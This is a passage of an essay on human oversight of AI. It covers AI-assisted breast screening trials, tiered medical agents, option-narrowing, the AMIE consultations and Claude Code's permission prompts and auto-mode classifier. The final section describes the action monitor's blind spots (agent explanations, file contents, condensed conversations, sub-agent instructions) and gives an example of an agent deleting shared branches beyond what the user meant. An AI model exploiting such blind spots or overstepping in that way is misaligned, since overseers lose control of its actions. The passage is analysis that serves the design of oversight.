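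The Lancet's announcement, as carried in ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*, said that AI-supported screening reduces later diagnoses by 12%. The trial does not support so strong a claim because, as *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* correctly reports, the reduction was not statistically significant.

The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant (p = 0.031), but it doesn't show how many of the extra cancers were worth finding early. AI-supported reading found 76 more cancers at screening, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. If all the extra cancers would otherwise have surfaced within two years, interval cancers should have fallen from 93 to fewer than 20. Most of the extra ones would therefore probably have surfaced later, or never. Early detection is valuable when a cancer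 is dangerous, but it leads to needless treatment when the cancer would never have caused trouble. It is fairly encouraging that the additional cancers were mostly small invasive ones that hadn't spread to the lymph nodes, and that there was no increase in the lowest-grade cancers confined to the milk ducts.

Non-inferiority is enough to justify the change for a clinic that is short of radiologists, because the clinic wants to save readings without missing more cancers. The trial supports using the method for that purpose. According to Lund University, many Swedish regions have begun to introduce it.

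The 44% saving applies only to reading scans, which is a small part of radiologists' work. Hovda and colleagues calculate that reading screening scans takes up 9% of radiologists' working time at Norwegian breast centres, so replacing one of the two readers with software would free 4.5%. Extra recalls can easily use up that time. Hovda and colleagues allow a minute for a reading and an hour for examining a woman who has been recalled, so one extra recall takes as much time as sixty readings. If software saved one reading per woman, a rise of 1.7 percentage points in the recall rate would cancel the whole saving. In MASAI the recall rate went from 1.9% to 2.1%, a difference that could be due to chance.

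### Normal tags and a safety net in Germany

In the German study, PRAIM, two radiologists still read every scan, but AI changed the information they had. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) covers 461,818 women screened at 12 sites. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one radiologist filed the report in an AI-supported viewer made by the company Vara.

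The software tagged the least suspicious scans, more than half of the total, as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. For the most suspicious 1.5%, it provided a "safety net". The radiologist first read the scan without help. If she judged it unsuspicious, the software showed an alert and marked the suspicious area. She then had to reconsider, and could accept or reject the suggestion.

This reverses the usual monitoring arrangement. The person decides by default while the machine monitors and intervenes, although the person still makes the final decision. Because the alert comes after she has made her own judgement, it gives her no reason to skip the first look.

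In the AI group, the safety net covered 3,959 scans. For 1,726 of them, no alert appeared because the radiologist hadn't dismissed the scan. The other 2,233 produced alerts, and radiologists accepted 1,077 of these. The accepted alerts led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. The 154,891 scans tagged normal yielded 20 cancers.

That is one cancer for every 11 alerts, compared with one for about every 7,700 normal-tagged scans. The median reading time was 99 seconds for safety-net scans, 16 seconds for normal-tagged scans and 30 seconds for the rest. If every scan took its group's median time, radiologists would spend about 18 minutes per cancer found among the alerts and 34 hours per cancer found among the normal-tagged scans. Both figures are rough because medians don't reflect how long the longest readings took, but the gap is far too large for this to change the comparison.

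Ten of every eleven alerts didn't lead to a cancer diagnosis. That false alarm rate is about as bad as the rate for the warnings that the chair buyer would soon stop reading, yet the radiologists accepted nearly half of the alerts. One likely reason is that alerts appeared for fewer than one woman in a hundred. Missing a cancer is also much worse than ordering the wrong chair, so a 9% chance of finding a cancer easily justifies spending another minute and a half.

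Both yields are uncertain. Eisemann and colleagues write that the 204 cancers would have been missed without the safety net, but the other radiologist might have caught some of them. The 20 cancers among normal-tagged scans are a minimum, since any that both readers missed will be found only during follow-up.

The tag may also make radiologists less attentive. In the control group, where neither radiologist used the AI viewer to report, radiologists found 25 cancers among 107,164 scans that the software, running in the background, had classed as normal. This was nearly twice the rate in the AI group. The numbers are small and the groups weren't randomised, so this is only a hint. The shorter reading times would fit with it, though some of that difference must reflect easier scans.

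### What if nobody read the normal scans?

Eisemann and colleagues also modelled a scenario in which the software cleared every scan it tagged as normal without a radiologist seeing it. Reading work would fall by 56.7%. Compared with the control group, the cancer detection rate would still be 16.7% higher (it was 17.6% higher in the actual AI group), and the recall rate would be 15% lower.

Little would be lost because radiologists found few cancers among the scans tagged normal. They recalled 1,905 women with such scans, and 20 had cancer. Leaving those scans unread would have missed the 20 cancers and spared 1,885 women an unnecessary recall. People will disagree about whether that is worthwhile, and a health service would have to justify it to the women whose cancers were missed. The modelled result also depends on radiologists reading the remaining scans just as well if they saw no others.

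The whole German comparison has a more basic problem, because radiologists chose scan by scan whether to use the AI viewer, and the tag was already visible in the list. Some read all the normal-tagged scans in the AI viewer and then switched to their usual software for the others. They had practical reasons; for instance, the AI viewer at first couldn't enlarge all four images at once. But this habit moved suspicious scans into the control group and made the AI group look healthier than it was. MASAI avoided this by randomising the women, and its radiologists rolled a die before each session to decide which group's scans they would read.

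Eisemann and colleagues had to change their analysis plan. They estimated how likely each scan was to end up in the AI group, given which radiologists read it and whether it had the normal tag, and gave the most weight to scans that could have ended up in either group. This correction widened the gap in cancer detection between the AI and control groups, from 6.4 against 6.0 per 1,000 women to 6.7 against 5.7. The AI group's recall rate was higher than the control group's before the correction (44.5 against 38.4 per 1,000) and slightly lower after it (37.4 against 38.3).

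The correction is probably sound, because the same analysis showed a difference of only 0.8% when it was run with a placebo intervention that should have had no effect. Still, the size of the German benefit depends on a statistical model in a way that the Swedish result doesn't. The yield of the alerts is less affected by this problem because it doesn't rely on comparing the two groups.

### One model in seventeen workflows

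Sweden and Germany used different software, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the workflow. The Scottish GEMINI study, reported in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026), used a single system, Mia. It assessed 17 ways of using Mia on the scans of 10,889 women in the Grampian region, varying the system's role and the threshold at which it recommended a recall.

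Only one of the workflows ran live in full. All the women had ordinary double reading by radiologists who couldn't see the software's results. Two or three senior readers then looked at the scan again, with the suspicious areas marked, if the software recommended a recall but the original readers had decided against one. The researchers simulated the workflows that save readings, using the readers' recorded opinions and the software's recorded results. In one of these, the software replaces the second reader whenever neither it nor the first reader recommends a recall.

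These are four of the results, compared with ordinary double reading, which found 106 cancers.

| Workflow | Live or simulated | Cancers found | Recalls | Readings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Extra review, lower threshold | Live | 11 more | +11.3% | +6% |
| Extra review, higher threshold | Simulated | 10 more | +9.3% | +4% |
| Software as second reader for agreed negatives | Simulated | Same | −12.2% | −37% |
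| Agreed negatives plus live extra review | Part live, part simulated | 11 more | −0.8% | −31% |

The same model can therefore add work or remove more than a third of it, depending on where it is used in the workflow. Recalls fall in the third workflow because a second reader sometimes wants to recall a woman whom the first would have cleared, and the case then goes to arbitration. When the software replaces the second reader, that disagreement never arises. In these data, none of the avoided recalls would have found a cancer. The fourth workflow adds reviews, which offset part of the reduction in work.

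At the higher threshold for the extra review, the software sends 896 scans for another look, which leads to 45 recalls and finds 10 cancers. The lower threshold adds 449 scans, 10 recalls and one cancer, so the yield drops from one cancer in 90 reviews to one in 449 for the additional reviews. Most reviews took no more than half a minute, so the additional 449 would take each reviewer less than four hours. Many programmes would accept that to find one more cancer, but they should choose the threshold by weighing the burden of a review against the harm of a missed cancer, as with the invoices, rather than simply take the vendor's setting.

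With only 106 cancers in the baseline, a difference of one could easily be chance, so the study doesn't provide enough evidence to rank similar workflows by how many cancers they find. The differences in workload are more reliable, but the 31% saving applies only if one person does each extra review. The clinic used two or three people, and the saving is 25% with two and 19% with three.

Simulation also can't show how people would respond to a new arrangement. A first reader who knows that no colleague will read the scans after her may become more cautious and recall more women. The savings don't apply to about a tenth of the scans sent to the software, because those scans fell outside what it was approved to read.

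In the live review, the reviewers and the software corrected each other's errors, partly because they relied on different evidence. The senior readers dismissed 1,290 flagged scans, 53.6% of them because earlier mammograms, which the software didn't take into account, showed no notable change. Four of the 11 extra cancers had already been through ordinary arbitration, where people had decided against a recall.

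### Medical agents that escalate through tiers

The nearest counterpart among AI agents is the system in *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), in which language models play hospital staff. It is modelled on how a nurse refers a case to a physician and the physician to a specialist. One example starts with a doctor who wants help wording a text apologising to a dialysis patient for prescribing the wrong drugs.

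A recruiting agent first lists the expertise the case needs, which in this example is a pharmacist, a physician and someone who knows medical ethics or risk management. A routing agent then assigns each expert to one of three tiers. The agents in the lowest occupied tier each give a risk level, a confidence score, their reasoning and a yes or no on escalation. If any of them says yes, the agents above can accept or refuse the case. At the end, another agent reads everything and writes the final assessment. The example case went up through the tiers, and the system rated it critical and called for an immediate investigation of the error.

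The second tier turned down 15% of the cases sent to it, and the third tier turned down about 30%. These refusals save work at the top, but they also add a point at which a dangerous case can be dismissed. In MASAI, nobody could send a scan with a score of 10 back to a single reader.

The system outperformed the alternatives on four of five safety benchmarks, by up to 8.2 percentage points. On medical triage with Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 62.0%, against 57.1% for the best alternative. That benchmark measures whether an answer matches a specified value, such as fairness or avoiding risk, so a high score doesn't mean patients would do better.

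Removing the first tier did the most damage, partly as expected, since that tier had up to three agents and the third had only one. A second experiment is stronger evidence of the first tier's importance. Using the strongest models in the first tier and weaker ones above it was almost as safe as using the strongest everywhere, while the reverse order was less safe.

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (2026) recommends nearly the opposite order, in which cheap models sort the cases, the best models judge only the ambiguous or risky ones, and people come last. It warns that a mediocre model reporting directly to people would bury them in false alarms. The two positions can be reconciled, because what matters is how many dangerous cases the first tier misses, and a cheap model can be good at catching them, as the screener Jev was. A hospital would have to measure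 the misses on its own cases before choosing the cheap option.

### When the agents ask for a doctor

Kim and colleagues' system can also request a human review, and it tended to do so when its confidence was high. Most cases with confidence above 0.90 were ones it had rated high or critical risk. This is reasonable because errors in critical cases do more harm. But cases can go unreviewed when the agents wrongly rate them as harmless with high confidence.

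Six doctors then worked through 20 triage scenarios, deciding each one themselves before they saw the system's assessment. The system got 8 right (40%) on its own and 12 right (60%) with the doctors' feedback, while the doctors alone averaged 51.8%. The feedback corrected four wrong answers and didn't change any right ones to wrong. This is promising but weak evidence, because if feedback were as likely to harm an answer as to help it, all four changes would still be corrections one time in sixteen.

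The doctors agreed moderately well on whether human oversight had been necessary. They agreed poorly on whether the system's output was appropriate, and not at all on how confident they were that it had dealt with the main safety risks. So it isn't clear what a correct escalation would be in some of these cases. The study also provides little evidence about routing, because the doctors reviewed all 20 scenarios. Measuring how many cases the system wrongly withholds from doctors requires reviewing the ones it would have withheld.

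HetMedAgent, another medical system, described in *Why Specialist Models Still Matter* (2026), refers a case to a clinician when its uncertainty exceeds a threshold, and adjusts that threshold based on the clinician's response. The threshold rises by 0.001 each time the clinician accepts the system's decision, so the system refers cases slightly less often, and falls by 0.001 each time the clinician changes the decision.

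Under this rule, the threshold stops drifting only when clinicians change half of the decisions they see. In Scotland, where senior readers changed 55 of 1,345 decisions, the rule would have raised the threshold 1,290 times and lowered it 55 times. Reviews would have become steadily rarer, even though they found 11 cancers. The rule would also give the system more autonomy when a tired clinician accepts everything. A better rule would account for how much harm each correction prevented.

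### What doesn't carry over to agents

The screening results depend on conditions that rarely hold for agents. The software did one narrow task, and its makers could set thresholds using large collections of scans with known outcomes. An agent's tasks vary much more, and in the programming experiments described earlier, agents' confidence in finished code barely predicted whether the code was good. Kim and colleagues' agents may also all run on the same underlying model with different instructions. The researchers acknowledge that such agents can make the same mistakes, in which case a second or third tier adds less than a second radiologist would.

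A mammogram also doesn't change while it waits to be read, whereas an agent that misjudges a step may have sent a message or changed a record before anyone reviews that step.

The biggest difference between the screening studies and agent pipelines is how much human review low-risk cases get. In every live part of the three studies, at least one radiologist read every scan. MASAI, the Swedish trial, tested one reader against two, and only the German model went down to none, which was not tried live. Companies that route cases through agents usually want the easy ones to get no human review, and MASAI didn't test whether that is safe. These companies also have no equivalent of the cancer registry from which the Swedish researchers learned of missed cases. A hospital using tiered agents would need to check a random sample of the cases that never left the first tier, as suggested for the invoices.

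## A wildfire game and a medical consultation: agents that prepare options

In breast screening, the software's score determined how many people looked at a scan. An agent that prepares options influences the decision more directly. It can narrow a long list of possible actions to a few, or write one complete proposal for the person to edit. Both save work, but the person may not notice how many choices the agent has already made.

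### A fire with some moves greyed out

Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions*, had people play a game in which they fought a wildfire on a map of 100 tiles. At every step, a burning tile can set fire to the healthy tiles next to it, and tiles with many trees catch fire more easily. A burning tile burns out by itself after three steps. The player can choose one burning tile to put out per step, which leaves it burnt and unable to catch fire again. The score is the number of healthy tiles left when the fire is over.

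The agent is a neural network trained on 150,000 simulated games. For each burning tile, it estimates how well the game will go if that tile is put out next. Acting alone, it would choose the tile with the highest estimate. In the experiment, its estimates determined which tiles the player could click, and the rest appeared faded.

To build this set, the system first rescales the estimates so that the best tile has a score of 1 and the worst a score of 0. It then draws a small random bonus *W*, typically around 0.01, and adds it to every score except the best. The player can choose the best tile and any other tile *a* for which

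score(*a*) + *W* ≥ 1 − ε.

Suppose four burning tiles score 1, 0.95, 0.89 and 0, and ε is 0.1. With a bonus of 0.005, the player can choose between the first two tiles. With a bonus of 0.015, the player can also choose the third.

The number ε controls how much choice the player has. When ε is 1, the player can choose any burning tile and so plays unaided. At 0, the agent's top-ranked tile is nearly always the only option. For values in between, the number of available tiles depends on the fire. If one tile is clearly best, the player can click only that one, but if several are about equally good, the player can choose among them.

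When only two tiles are burning, the rescaling gives one a score of 1 and the other 0, however close the agent's original estimates were. A player with ε at 0.1 then has no choice between them.

Straitouri and colleagues choose ε by trial. Their search splits the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and tests the midpoint of each in a number of games. It then drops the intervals that do clearly worse than the best one, splits each remaining interval in half and repeats the test with more games. The search works only if similar values of ε give similar results, and the random bonus is there to ensure that. Without the bonus, a tile that scores 0.89 would be available in every game at an ε of 0.111 and in none at 0.109.

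They prove a limit on how fast the average reward can change with ε, and the limit doesn't depend on the number of actions. For this game the limit is too loose to be useful in practice, since it would allow a change of more than 15,000 tiles when ε moves by 0.01. They gave the search a much stricter limit instead.

Tuning also takes a lot of data. One run drew 30,000 results from the recorded games, nearly twice the number of games people had played. The method therefore suits decisions that people make thousands of times and whose results can be measured quickly, unlike buying office chairs.

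### How much the players added

The researchers recruited 1,600 people online to play ten games each. They ran 400 games at each value of ε and doubled the pay of the best tenth of players to motivate them. At the best value of ε, around 0.1, the average reward was 29.65% higher than for people playing alone and 2.31% higher than for the agent alone.

The reward is minus the number of tiles that catch fire, so a reward 30% higher means about 30% fewer tiles lost. The two percentages imply that the agent alone lost about 28% fewer tiles than people alone did, so nearly all of the improvement over unaided play came from the agent. For instance, if people alone lost 50 tiles, the agent alone would lose 36.0, and a person and the agent together would lose 35.2.

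The difference between the pair and the agent was statistically significant (p = 0.01). It may be slightly exaggerated, because the researchers picked the best ε using the same games in which they measured the gain.

A person and an agent can do better together than either does alone when they make different mistakes. Suppose a game has ten moves, and on eight of them one tile is clearly best. The agent always finds that tile, while a person playing alone finds it 75% of the time. On the other two moves several tiles are close, and the agent picks the best tile 50% of the time and the person 60%. On average the agent makes 9 good moves and the person 7.2. If the system allows only the agent's tile on the eight clear moves and lets the person choose on the other two, the pair averages 9.2.

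People often misjudge when to trust an agent, but the player doesn't have to make that decision because the set of options settles it. The design also made some improvement close to guaranteed, because the range of ε includes both unaided play and near-total control by the agent, and the best setting can't be worse on average than either end. The experiment therefore had to establish the size of the gain, and the gain over the agent alone was small. Straitouri and colleagues expect people to be most useful when they know something that the system doesn't, such as what a patient said to the doctor. In the game, the agent had the state of the whole map, so the players may have had little to add.

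### Conformal prediction sets

Earlier experiments of this kind used classification tasks, in which a person picks one label for each case. Building the set is simpler for these tasks, and the usual method is conformal prediction.

Suppose a model assigns invoices to accounts, such as furniture or travel, and gives each account a probability. The company takes 99 old invoices for which it knows the right account. It gives each one a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the right account, so a high score means the model was far off. The company is willing to leave the right account out of the set 10% of the time. It sorts the 99 scores from smallest to largest and takes as its cut-off the one in position

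(99 + 1) × (1 − 0.10) = 90.

Say the 90th smallest score is 0.70. For a new invoice, the set then contains every account with a probability of at least 30%. If the model gives 55% to furniture, 35% to office supplies and 10% to software, the clerk chooses between the first two. If it gives 92% to furniture, furniture is the only option.

If the new invoice comes from the same source as the old ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in a ranking of all 100 invoices. In 90 of those places, the score is no higher than the cut-off, so the set includes the right account with a probability of at least 90%. This holds however poor the model is, though a poor model produces larger sets.

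The guarantee holds only on average over all invoices. If one invoice in nine is a legal bill, the set could contain the right account for 95% of ordinary invoices but only 50% of legal bills. A set with a single account also isn't necessarily 90% likely to be right. The guarantee averages over the choice of old invoices too, and with a different 99, the true share would typically be about three percentage points away from 90%. Like the guarantee for invoice fields described earlier, it no longer holds if new invoices stop resembling the old ones.

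It also doesn't cover what the clerk does with the set. If the sets contain the right account only 90% of the time, a clerk who has to choose from them can't be right much more than 90% of the time. Someone who would get 95% right unaided would do worse with the sets. The company therefore has to consider the clerk's own accuracy when it sets the error allowance.

People seem to benefit from sets whose length varies with the difficulty of the case. In a randomised trial, Cresswell, Sui and colleagues found that people were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same guarantee (*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, 2024). But *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) points out that the best way to use such a set is not fully defined. A clerk who sees two accounts without their probabilities can't tell whether the model rated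 them equally likely or rated one much more likely than the other.

The sets of options in the wildfire game have no such guarantee. Each move changes the fire, so the positions players reach depend on their earlier choices and no longer resemble a fixed sample of old cases. Straitouri and colleagues instead tune the sets on the result of the whole game, which has the advantage of reflecting how players use the sets.

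### A consultation with the advice left out

A medical consultation has too many possible outcomes to present as a few tiles for a person to click. Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), which interviews patients by text chat, can prepare a full draft instead. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes a version called guardrailed AMIE, or g-AMIE, that must not give the patient a diagnosis or recommend treatment. A physician later reviews its work and decides what to tell the patient.

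The work goes through five stages:

1. A dialogue agent asks about the patient's symptoms, past illnesses, medicines and family history.
2. When it has enough for a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions that help to tell them apart.
3. It summarises the conversation, lets the patient correct the summary and explains that a physician will review the case.
4. Another agent writes a note in the standard medical format. The note covers what the patient reported, any measurements, the likely diagnoses and a plan. The agent also drafts a message to the patient.
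5. The physician reads all this next to the transcript, edits it, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

During the interview, a separate guardrail agent checks each reply for medical advice and, if necessary, rewrites it before the patient sees it. The physician doesn't have to supervise each conversation live, so one physician can review cases whenever there is time.

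Vedadi and colleagues tested the arrangement with actors who played patients in 60 invented scenarios. Each actor played the same scenario three times: with g-AMIE, one of 20 early-career physicians, and one of 20 nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians were also barred from giving advice and wrote the same kinds of documents as g-AMIE. Twenty physicians with more experience then reviewed the drafts without knowing who had written them, and 19 others rated the results. An automated grader compared the diagnoses and plans with the answers written for each scenario.

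| | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Early-career physicians |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Interviews without medical advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Share of expected next steps in the plan | 38.5% | 34.1% | 32.9% |
| Message sent, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Overall quality after review rated favourably | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

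The comparison puts the clinicians at a disadvantage because they had no training in interviewing by text without giving advice. Physicians in particular learn to connect the questions they ask with the diagnosis they are forming. Vedadi and colleagues warn against reading the table as a ranking of the professions or as a measure of ordinary care. The first row is also less clear than it looks, because what counts as advice is debatable. When three raters judged 1,309 turns from earlier conversations, they agreed on 80% of them.

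Reviewing a g-AMIE case took about 40% less of a physician's time than a complete text consultation did in an earlier study. The saving over a normal appointment could be quite different, because this comparison is across two studies and typing to a patient is slow. Reviewing g-AMIE's drafts took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' drafts, probably because g-AMIE wrote much longer notes. In interviews, the physicians described reviewing as hard work.

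### What the physicians' edits did

Across the three groups, the physicians thought that 40% of the draft sections they reviewed needed a clinically significant change. But for g-AMIE, the raters found that the diagnoses had improved after editing in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and become worse in 13. If edits were equally likely to help or harm, a split at least that uneven would happen about one time in twenty. The clinicians' diagnoses improved more often after editing, in 10 scenarios for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants and 12 for the early-career physicians.

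One reason may be that g-AMIE's diagnoses were better to begin with, so edits were more likely to make them worse. The raters and the reviewing physicians may also have wanted different things from the notes. Many edits shortened the note, for example by deleting the reasons for the diagnosis, and a rater could easily count that as a loss. The researchers also found that physicians consistently corrected details that g-AMIE had made up or got wrong. Those edits were clearly useful, but the ratings may not reflect them well.

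Physicians' edits to g-AMIE's drafts tended to make the choice of tests worse and the follow-up arrangements better. If a larger study confirms this, a clinic could ask physicians to concentrate on the follow-up and change the tests only when they have a specific reason.

Overall, the raters judged the physician's final decision appropriate in half of the g-AMIE cases, compared with at most 40% for either group of clinicians. In another 43.3% of the g-AMIE cases, they thought the physician hadn't edited the message appropriately. The pipeline with g-AMIE did best of the three, but physicians still left a great deal uncorrected at the review stage, and it isn't clear that the diagnoses improved.

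### AMIE with real patients

In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested a newer version of AMIE at a primary care clinic in Boston. Between April and November 2025, 100 patients chatted with it up to five days before an urgent appointment. This version was allowed to discuss possible diagnoses with them. Before the appointment, the patient's doctor was supposed to receive the transcript and a summary, including the list of possible diagnoses.

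A physician watched every chat live, ready to stop it if the patient was in danger or distress, if AMIE might cause harm or if the patient asked to end it. Nobody had to stop a chat, but with 100 chats, the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The Lancet has since published the study, and according to TechTarget's *Google AI chatbot performs well in primary care settings*, the researchers flagged one hallucination (a false statement by the model) and gave clinical clarification in five cases.

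AMIE also wrote a plan for each patient, but the doctors never saw it. In a blind comparison, raters found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between AMIE's plans and the doctors', but the doctors' plans were more practical and more cost-effective. Doctors know what their clinic can arrange, and that knowledge should make them useful as editors. This study couldn't test whether they would use it to improve AMIE's draft.

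In February 2026, *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care* (Schaekermann and Chen, 2026) announced a study with the US healthcare provider Included Health to compare AI-supported virtual care with standard practice. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the study as ongoing.

### When the right option is missing

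The Boston results show that the length of a list matters a lot. Brodeur and colleagues checked the patients' records eight weeks later and compared the final diagnosis with AMIE's list for the 98 patients who had kept their appointments.

| Diagnoses counted | Patients whose final diagnosis was included | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First only | 55 | 56% |
| First three | 73 | 75% |
| First seven | 88 | 90% |

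If doctors had been allowed to choose only from the first three diagnoses on the list, a quarter of the patients could not have received the right one. But the doctors, unlike the wildfire players, were free to ignore the list, so when a diagnosis was missing they only lost a hint.

The players still did better, partly because of how the game works. The measured gain already includes the times the system hid the best tile, so on average hiding tiles prevented more harm than it caused. A wrongly hidden tile may also become available on the next step. A patient whose disease is left off a closed list could still be seriously harmed, however well the system does on average. Where a rare omission could be disastrous, the person deciding needs a way to choose an option that isn't on the list.

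But longer lists take more time to read and can alarm patients who see them. TechTarget mentions one patient whose anxiety seemed to increase after AMIE listed lymphoma, a blood cancer, as a possibility.

Ideally, a system would offer a longer list when it was likely to be wrong, as a conformal set tends to do. But AMIE's uncertainty was a poor guide to whether its final list was correct. Brodeur and colleagues found that the uncertainty fell by a similar amount over the conversation either way, so a doctor who looked at AMIE's confidence would get little warning that the answer was missing.

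Omissions were a much bigger problem in the plans. In the simulated consultations, g-AMIE's full list of diagnoses contained the right one in 91.7% of scenarios, but its plans covered only 38.5% of the expected next steps. Some of the missing steps were probably optional, since the clinicians' plans covered even fewer. Still, reviewers have the most to add to the plan, and the physicians seem to have recognized this. They saw a clinically significant reason to edit it in half of the g-AMIE cases, more often than for any other part of the draft. They commonly added tests or more urgent care.

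Adding a missing step is harder than correcting a wrong one, because nothing on the page points to it. The transcript helps only if the physician reads it while asking what else should be done. A short checklist for each common complaint, written before anyone sees the draft, would be an easy way to prompt that question.

### Anchoring on a draft

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to the first answer one sees. A single draft seems more likely to cause it than a list, because a list shows the reader alternatives. The physicians who supervised the Boston chats warned that AMIE could anchor a doctor's diagnosis.

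The g-AMIE experiment gives the objection only limited support. Physicians sent 93.3% of g-AMIE's messages, but good drafts would also lead to a high acceptance rate, and the physicians made plenty of changes. Anchoring would explain the errors they left in, but not why their edits worsened more diagnoses than they improved.

The experiment can't settle the question because every reviewing physician saw a draft. A proper test would give some physicians only the transcript, give others the transcript with a draft that contained a known error, and count how many in each group reached the right diagnosis. If the second group did worse, the draft would be the cause.

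In Boston, anchoring could even have made AMIE look more accurate. For 52 of the 98 patients, no test confirmed the final diagnosis, so the record mostly contained the judgement of a doctor who might have read AMIE's list first. If the list influenced the doctor, the two would agree more often, which would raise AMIE's measured accuracy. AMIE did tend to be more accurate for these 52 patients than for the 46 whose diagnosis a test had confirmed, but cases that need no test are often easier, which would produce the same pattern. Doctors had read the material and answered the survey in 44 cases. In 57% of these, they thought the material had definitely or probably changed what they did, which could reflect either good advice or anchoring.

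One precaution is to have the physician form an opinion first, as the German radiologists did, by reading the transcript and writing down a leading diagnosis before opening the draft. This would take up some of the time the draft saves, so a clinic could reserve it for serious complaints or for a random sample of cases. The clinic could use the sample to measure how often the draft changes a physician's mind for the worse.

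### Who decides what goes on the list

Even a list without mistakes reflects someone's idea of what matters. In the wildfire game this did no harm, because the researchers trained the agent to save as many tiles as possible and the players wanted the same thing. The experiment doesn't show what would happen if the agent had a different aim. But the agent accounted for about 28 of the 30 percentage points by which the pair outperformed people alone, so one that ranked the tiles by another goal could presumably have shifted the results a long way toward that goal, even with the players making every move.

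Suppose the company that needs forty chairs uses an agent supplied by an online marketplace, and the agent favours sellers who pay the marketplace a higher commission. The buyer carefully picks the best of three offers, but the agent has already dropped better ones. Even without a conflict of interest, an agent that ranks chairs by price and delivery time can leave out the ones that last longest if nobody told it to consider durability.

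The medical draft's format has a similar bias. Physicians could finish a case on screen either by sending the message or by requesting a follow-up consultation. In interviews, they said they wanted more flexible ways to contact the patient or escalate the case. Some might have decided differently if the screen had included a button for asking the patient one more question, however good the draft was.

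A company that repeatedly makes the same kind of decision can measure what its agent's lists leave out. Straitouri and colleagues had some people play with every tile available, and a purchasing department could similarly give its buyers the full list of suppliers for a random tenth of orders. If the buyers often choose a supplier that the agent would have dropped, and those orders turn out at least as well, the agent's list is too short or its ranking ignores something the buyers care about.

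## Claude Code permission prompts: approving each action

A developer using a coding agent may have to approve dozens or hundreds of actions a day, which leaves less time to read each one than a buyer has when approving a single order for chairs. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reads and edits code in the developer's own files and runs shell commands, which are typed instructions that can do anything from listing a folder to deleting a database. In its original mode, which Anthropic now calls Manual, it can read freely but needs the user's approval for most edits, commands and network connections.

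### What users did with the prompts

Users were accepting 93% of permission prompts when Anthropic launched an alternative in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August they were accepting 97%, according to the company's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). But they rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for approval.

A reviewer who read every prompt carefully would still approve 97% of them if 97% were harmless, so the approval rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. The comparison with plans suggests they may have, but people reject plans when they prefer another approach as well as when the plan is dangerous. Plans are also easier to judge because they describe the overall direction of the work, while a prompt shows a single command out of context.

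The ways people avoided the prompts are better evidence of fatigue. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts switched off, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules covered every command that starts with "python", and a Python script can do almost anything. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the same kind of rule among users of its coding agent, Codex.

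Users who turn the prompts off can still watch the agent and interrupt it, but it no longer waits for their approval before acting. An automatic check therefore has to be compared with what users actually do, which is often to approve actions quickly or run sessions with the prompts off.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode replaces most of the prompts with a classifier, a second language model that reviews the agent's actions. Since August 2026 it has been the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans. An action goes through up to four steps:

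1. The user's own rules come first. They can forbid an action, allow it or require a prompt. Auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to let the agent run whatever code it likes.
2. Actions that only read, and edits to files inside the project, pass without review. There are exceptions for a few sensitive files, such as the agent's own settings. Developers can inspect and undo ordinary edits later, because version control keeps the earlier versions.
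3. Everything else goes to a fast filter, which answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags an action, the classifier looks at the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.

The classifier has to judge whether the user authorised the action, which is harder than spotting that it is risky. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of the code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and tried to delete them. Auto mode would block this because the deletion is hard to reverse and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

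The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve an action it should block, or the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. As a result, it can lack relevant context. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a job by its number, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up the number or invented it.

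When auto mode blocks an action, the agent is told and looks for a safer way to continue, usually without disturbing the user. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code starts prompting the user again. Approving the prompted action turns auto mode back on. In runs with no user to prompt, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, the blocked action doesn't happen and the agent keeps working, whereas the March version ended the run.

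Users can also set limits in conversation. If someone writes "don't push", the classifier blocks attempts to send code to a server. The classifier rereads the conversation at every check, so the limit can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation to save space, while a written rule stays in place.

### Checks on sub-agents

Claude Code can hand part of a task to a sub-agent, a separate agent with its own instructions. This creates a problem for a classifier that relies on the user's messages, because the sub-agent's instructions come from the main agent. If the main agent misread the request to clean up branches and told a sub-agent to delete them all, the sub-agent would seem to be doing what it was asked.

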